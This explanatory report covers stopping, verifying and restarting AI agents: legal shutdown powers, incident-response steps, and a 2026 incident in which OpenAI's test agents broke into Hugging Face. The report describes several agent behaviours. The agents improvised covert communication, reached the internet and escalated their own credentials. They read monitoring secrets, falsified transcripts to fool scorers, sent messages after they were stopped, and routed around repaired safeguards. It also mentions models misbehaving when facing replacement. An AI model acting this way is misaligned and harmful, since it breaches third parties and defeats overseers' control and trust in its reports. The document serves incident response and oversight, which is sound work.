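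Officials could explain the order without publishing the jailbreak by dividing the evidence according to who needs it. The public would get a summary of the threat, the scope of the order and its expiry date. Just Security likewise urged Commerce to publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would resolve it and whether other models might face similar restrictions. The company would get, in confidence, the technical details it needed to fix the problem. A judge and a few members of Congress could examine the intelligence in private. The four House members offered to hold a classified session.

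### Cutting the power lawfully

An order to a developer achieves little if the developer cannot stop the system. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States had to cut an AI system's electricity tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could legally do so quickly. If private companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the best-known federal emergency power over electricity, lets the Energy Department order the "temporary" connection of power plants or transmission lines in a war or emergency, as *The President and the Power Grid* explains. Officials who used it to disconnect a data centre instead would be stretching the law at least as far as Commerce did in June, and the utility might reasonably wait for a judge to rule before obeying.

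Colgan and colleagues expect that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. In a lesser emergency, a utility would still worry about being sued. A statute could protect companies that obey a disconnection order in good faith and specify in advance which judge or official may issue one at night.

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry it out. The Kill Switch Act has this weakness because its emergency orders go to the AI company, not to the utility, the internet carrier or the building's owner. Until that changes, a contract may be the fastest lawful route to a shutdown. A data centre's terms could allow it to disconnect a tenant's servers when it receives credible evidence of an attack, and could name the person who will answer emergency calls at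 night.

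## Carrying out a stop, confirming it and deciding on restart

At 02:14 the retailer's duty manager agrees to revoke the coding agent's key and pause the agent. The engineer now has to do both without letting the copy finish or destroying the evidence, then confirm that the agent has stopped.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes widely used guidance on handling computer incidents, and earlier editions described the work in detail. In the current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) explain that the details now change too often and vary too much between organisations for a single document to cover. They still expect responders to contain an incident, eradicate it and recover from it. A company that runs AI agents has to work out the individual steps itself, preferably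 before an incident.

### The order of the steps

For an agent like the retailer's, a workable order is:

1. *Preserve the logs and the agent's state.* The engineer locks the logs against deletion and saves a snapshot of the sandbox if that takes only seconds. Later steps may destroy some of this evidence.
2. *Cut off outside effects.* The cloud host blocks all transfers from the sandbox to outside accounts. Leaked data is the harm that nobody can undo, and the block works even if the agent has keys that nobody knows about.
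3. *Revoke credentials.* The engineer revokes the key that the agent created at 01:40, then any others it could use. A pause alone would leave the database open to anyone else who has the key.
4. *Halt the processes.* The engineer pauses the harness and ends the copying program, which could otherwise keep running without the agent.
5. *Look for what remains.* This includes other sessions, copies of the harness, scheduled jobs, and any accounts or keys that the agent created.
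6. *Confirm the stop from outside the system.* The engineer checks records that the agent could not have changed.
7. *Tell those affected.* They may need to protect themselves, and they may have seen something that the company missed.

Two people can do the second and third steps at the same time. If the company already knows that other organisations are in danger, somebody should call them immediately instead of waiting for the last step.

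### Keeping evidence or stopping the harm

Isolating an agent before shutting it down preserves the temporary state that a power cut would erase. That state may show where the agent sent data and which keys it was using.

OpenAI's response to the July incident shows why preserving evidence matters. OpenAI's agents had stored files in an outside account, and responders arranged to preserve those files and remove them from public view. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files on 20 July and contacted Hugging Face. If responders had deleted the files, they might have taken longer to identify the victim.

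Saving evidence also takes time. At a 23% chance of real trouble, each minute of delay costs the retailer an expected $23,000. Locking the logs takes five seconds, which costs about $2,000 and is probably worth it. Copying a disk takes ten minutes, which would cost $230,000, so the engineer should do that after isolating the system. If nobody can isolate a system that is about to injure someone, the operator should shut it down at once and accept the loss of evidence. Companies can make this choice easier by continuously sending logs to a place the agent cannot reach.

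Responders also have to keep the evidence away from other agents. On 19 July, agents issued themselves administrator credentials using key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage.

### The Hugging Face breach from the defenders' side

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, while trying to pass a test of their hacking abilities. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. The two companies saw different parts of the incident at different times.

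| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI could see | What Hugging Face could see | What the defenders stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | – | Nothing |
| 27 June | An alert, which on-call staff traced to a security test | – | Nothing |
| 5 July | A second alert, and signs of a break-in to an internal service | – | OpenAI took the service offline and paused testing until 7 July |
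| 11–13 July | Nothing that led staff to act | Signals that its monitoring combined into evidence of an intrusion | Hugging Face cut off the intruder |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | An AI agent was responsible, but not whose | Nothing further |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity involving internal accounts | – | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It had already replaced two of those credentials | OpenAI blocked the test and all outgoing traffic from research workloads |

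OpenAI could have stopped the agents but did not know they were attacking anyone, and Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. A spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. OpenAI's report confirms that it was unaware of the attack by its agents on 17 July, when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

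OpenAI was also slow to stop the agents after the alert on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI's later rule would normally have required a pause within 30 minutes of the alert, about two hours before the agents read these secrets.

All three of OpenAI's alerts came at a weekend. Most of the intrusion at Hugging Face also happened at a weekend. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions, according to noze's summary. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

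OpenAI estimates that its later monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents had reached the internet three days before the breach. But staff did receive an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue.

After connecting the two incidents, OpenAI paused the test and also stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Its products kept running for customers throughout.

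### Confirming that the system has stopped

A report that somebody has carried out a stop does not prove that the stop worked. OpenAI found one more checkpoint running six days after staff had reported the shutdown complete. A check of the busiest servers could easily have missed it, so it is safer to list every saved version and check each one.

The system's own records are poor evidence that it has stopped. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified some of the recorded actions. The falsifications they found were all small and seemed intended to fool the test's automatic scorer, not human investigators, but they could still mislead an operator who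 relied on the transcript.

Activity can also continue after an agent stops running. Some of OpenAI's agents set up automatic messages that went out after the agents had stopped. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on other devices and start again when people relax containment.

The retailer's engineer can make three checks that do not depend on the agent. First, the engineer tries the revoked key from another machine, which the cloud host should refuse. Second, the cloud host's network records should show no more data leaving the sandbox. Third, the host can say whether the receiving account is still growing. If it is still growing but the other two checks pass, the data may be leaving by a route that nobody has blocked.

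How long the engineer should watch depends on what could remain after the stop. A leftover job that runs every night would show no activity for most of the day, so an hour without activity is very weak evidence that it is gone. The retailer should keep watching until at least the end of the following night.

### Telling those affected

A useful notice tells people what to do, even if the company does not yet know the cause. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, three days after cutting off the agents. It did not yet know whether they had reached customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, promised to contact affected parties directly, and reported the incident to law enforcement.

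Publishing early may also have helped identify the source. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after the disclosure. In its report, OpenAI gives more credit to the alert on 19 July and the investigation that followed. Either way, staff who found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July already knew somebody had attacked the company.

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the likely connection the same day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July. It also had to notify organisations that knew less than Hugging Face and may have had no sign that anything was wrong. Its agents had used accounts on several other services and had broken into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

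### Restart as a second decision

The reasons for a stop do not settle when to end it. A stop can be justified by a small chance of serious harm, and that chance does not disappear because the agent has been quiet for a day. The person who wants to restart the system should write a new rationale showing that four conditions hold:

- Investigators have found the cause.
- Somebody has removed it.
- Somebody has tested the new safeguards.
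- A named person accepts the remaining risk.

OpenAI's restart on 7 July met these conditions only in part, as a comparison with its later restarts shows.

| Condition | Restart on 7 July | Restarts after 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Cause found | A weakness in one service, and credentials that many agents shared | Several causes, including impossible test tasks, the models' persistence and messages between agents |
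| Cause removed | OpenAI blocked the known routes and removed the shared credentials from new work | OpenAI removed the service from the environment and restricted network access; changes to training continued |
| Safeguards tested | Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but agents found another route by 8 July | OpenAI attacked its own research environments to test them, and ran smaller training experiments first |
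| Named person accepts the risk | Unclear | OpenAI planned to specify who may approve restoration |

In a later account, OpenAI concedes that when testing resumed in July, it did not yet understand the wider implications of the message board and the internet access. It had repaired the weakness the agents had used, but the agents still had the same tasks and the same tendency to look for another way around. Testing the repair could not have shown that other routes were closed.

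After the second stop, OpenAI resumed work in stages. It first restored a limited, more secure way for models to execute code. It then examined each research workload separately, and some resumed while others needed further changes. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to the new environments. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many workloads for its Astra model.

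Restarting one workload at a time limits the harm a mistake can cause. If the safeguards fail in a job without network access, the harm probably stays inside that job. Each restart also gives staff evidence for deciding on the next one, if they leave enough time to examine it.

The method is expensive. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimate that computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to Hugging Face specifically. A broader purpose may make them better, but they still need testing against the causes of this incident.

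Finding the cause of misbehaviour can take much longer than repairing a security weakness. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants investigators to answer, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would reliably address that. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI's review found that some training had rewarded agents for succeeding by unintended methods. A company that cannot wait for a complete answer could begin with work that would be safe even if the fault remained, such as answering questions without tools.

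Training also contributed to the problem when OpenAI paused its model for long tasks. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi connects the unwanted behaviour to training that taught the model not to give up. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI also found that the model remembered instructions less reliably during long tasks, so it changed the training to correct this. Users of that model decide whether a paused session continues, but they usually want the task finished. When the possible harm is serious, a company should therefore have somebody else approve the restart.

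At the retailer, the cloud host replies at 02:31 that the company owns the receiving account. It cannot say whether anyone chose the account for the migration, so the agent stays paused. At 07:30 the migration manager wakes up and explains that they opened the account on Tuesday evening and forgot to list it. The engineer then writes a second page:

> We recommend letting the coding agent resume the migration at 10:00 today. The incident had two causes, both supported by the cloud host's records. The migration manager opened the account for this migration but did not add it to the company's inventory, and the agent created a key because its existing one could not read the whole database. The account is now in the inventory, and the agent has a new key that can read only this database and expires tonight. The agent can send data only to this account and can no longer create keys. Using the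 agent's permissions, the engineer tried to send dummy data to another account and to create a key, and both attempts failed. We have not checked every file that the agent read before 01:40, so one could contain planted instructions, but the new limits should prevent these from causing a leak. The agent should be stopped again if it tries to send data elsewhere or create a key. The head of security accepted the remaining risk at 09:40.

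The migration manager explained last night's copy but did not approve the restart. The page also lists the new limits as a reason to restart, because an innocent explanation does not guarantee that the agent will behave well today.

### Keeping the weights

A shutdown is reversible only if somebody keeps the weights. Restarting a model from a stored file is easier than training it again, and a new training run might not produce the same behaviour. Keeping the weights also lets investigators test the model that caused the trouble.

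In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users value particular models, researchers may want to study old ones, and models might have interests that retirement could affect. The commitment does not require Anthropic to keep any model running.

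Stored weights remain a risk because somebody could steal them or restart the model without permission. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion and restricted researchers' access to it. Storing a model this way is usually better than deleting it, though deletion may be justified if the model is extremely dangerous and its owner cannot store it securely.

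### Judging the decision afterwards

The retailer's stop turned out to be unnecessary, but it was the right decision given the evidence available at 02:14. People tend to judge decisions by their outcomes, which psychologists call *outcome bias*. To counter it, the retailer could give the engineer's page to a reviewer who has not heard what the migration manager said, and ask what they would have done.

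Some decisions that went badly were still mistakes by the same standard. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that the activity came from an approved test. They also knew that agents meant to be isolated from one another had improvised a message board and were using an internal service to move through the network. A pause would have delayed some internal research. On those facts alone, stopping the test was probably the better choice, even though nobody could have known that the agents would attack Hugging Face.

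The leaders who handled the 5 July alert are harder to fault because, according to OpenAI, they did not know about the message board. But one team had seen the board in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June, so a fair review would ask why the people deciding did not know. Nelson and colleagues recommend sharing lessons as soon as responders identify them, instead of waiting until recovery is complete. If everyone who handled alerts had known what the May team saw, later alerts would have been easier to interpret.

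Reviewers should also distinguish between a system's behaviour and the conditions around it. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, separates what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed. At the retailer, the agent created a key, the company's settings allowed it to, and the cloud host confirmed that the agent had created the key. If reviewers blamed only the agent, those settings would stay unchanged.

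An outside review helps, but how much depends on its scope. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. The account therefore gives the public little independent evidence about whether staff made good decisions in June and early July.

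### Learning from false alarms

The stop at the retailer was needless because the inventory was out of date. The monitor correctly reported a large copy to an account missing from the inventory, so making the monitor less sensitive would be the wrong repair. The company should instead require every migration approval to name the receiving account, the time and the key. Changing the monitor would make more sense if it had mistaken an ordinary backup for a transfer.

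The company should also record the estimated chance of trouble at each stop and compare it with the results. If 23% is the right estimate, ten needless isolations in a row would still happen about 7% of the time. Twenty in a row would happen only about once in 200 times, so a run that long would be a good reason to revise the estimate. The company should still keep isolation as an option, because it is worthwhile at a probability of about 1%. At that probability, 100 needless isolations in a row would happen more than a third of the time.

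These records cover only the cases that the monitor flagged, so they can reveal false alarms but not misses. A company that counts only false alarms will keep finding reasons to stop its system less often. To find misses, the retailer should also have someone examine a random sample of runs that raised no flag and add any problems they find to the monitor's tests.
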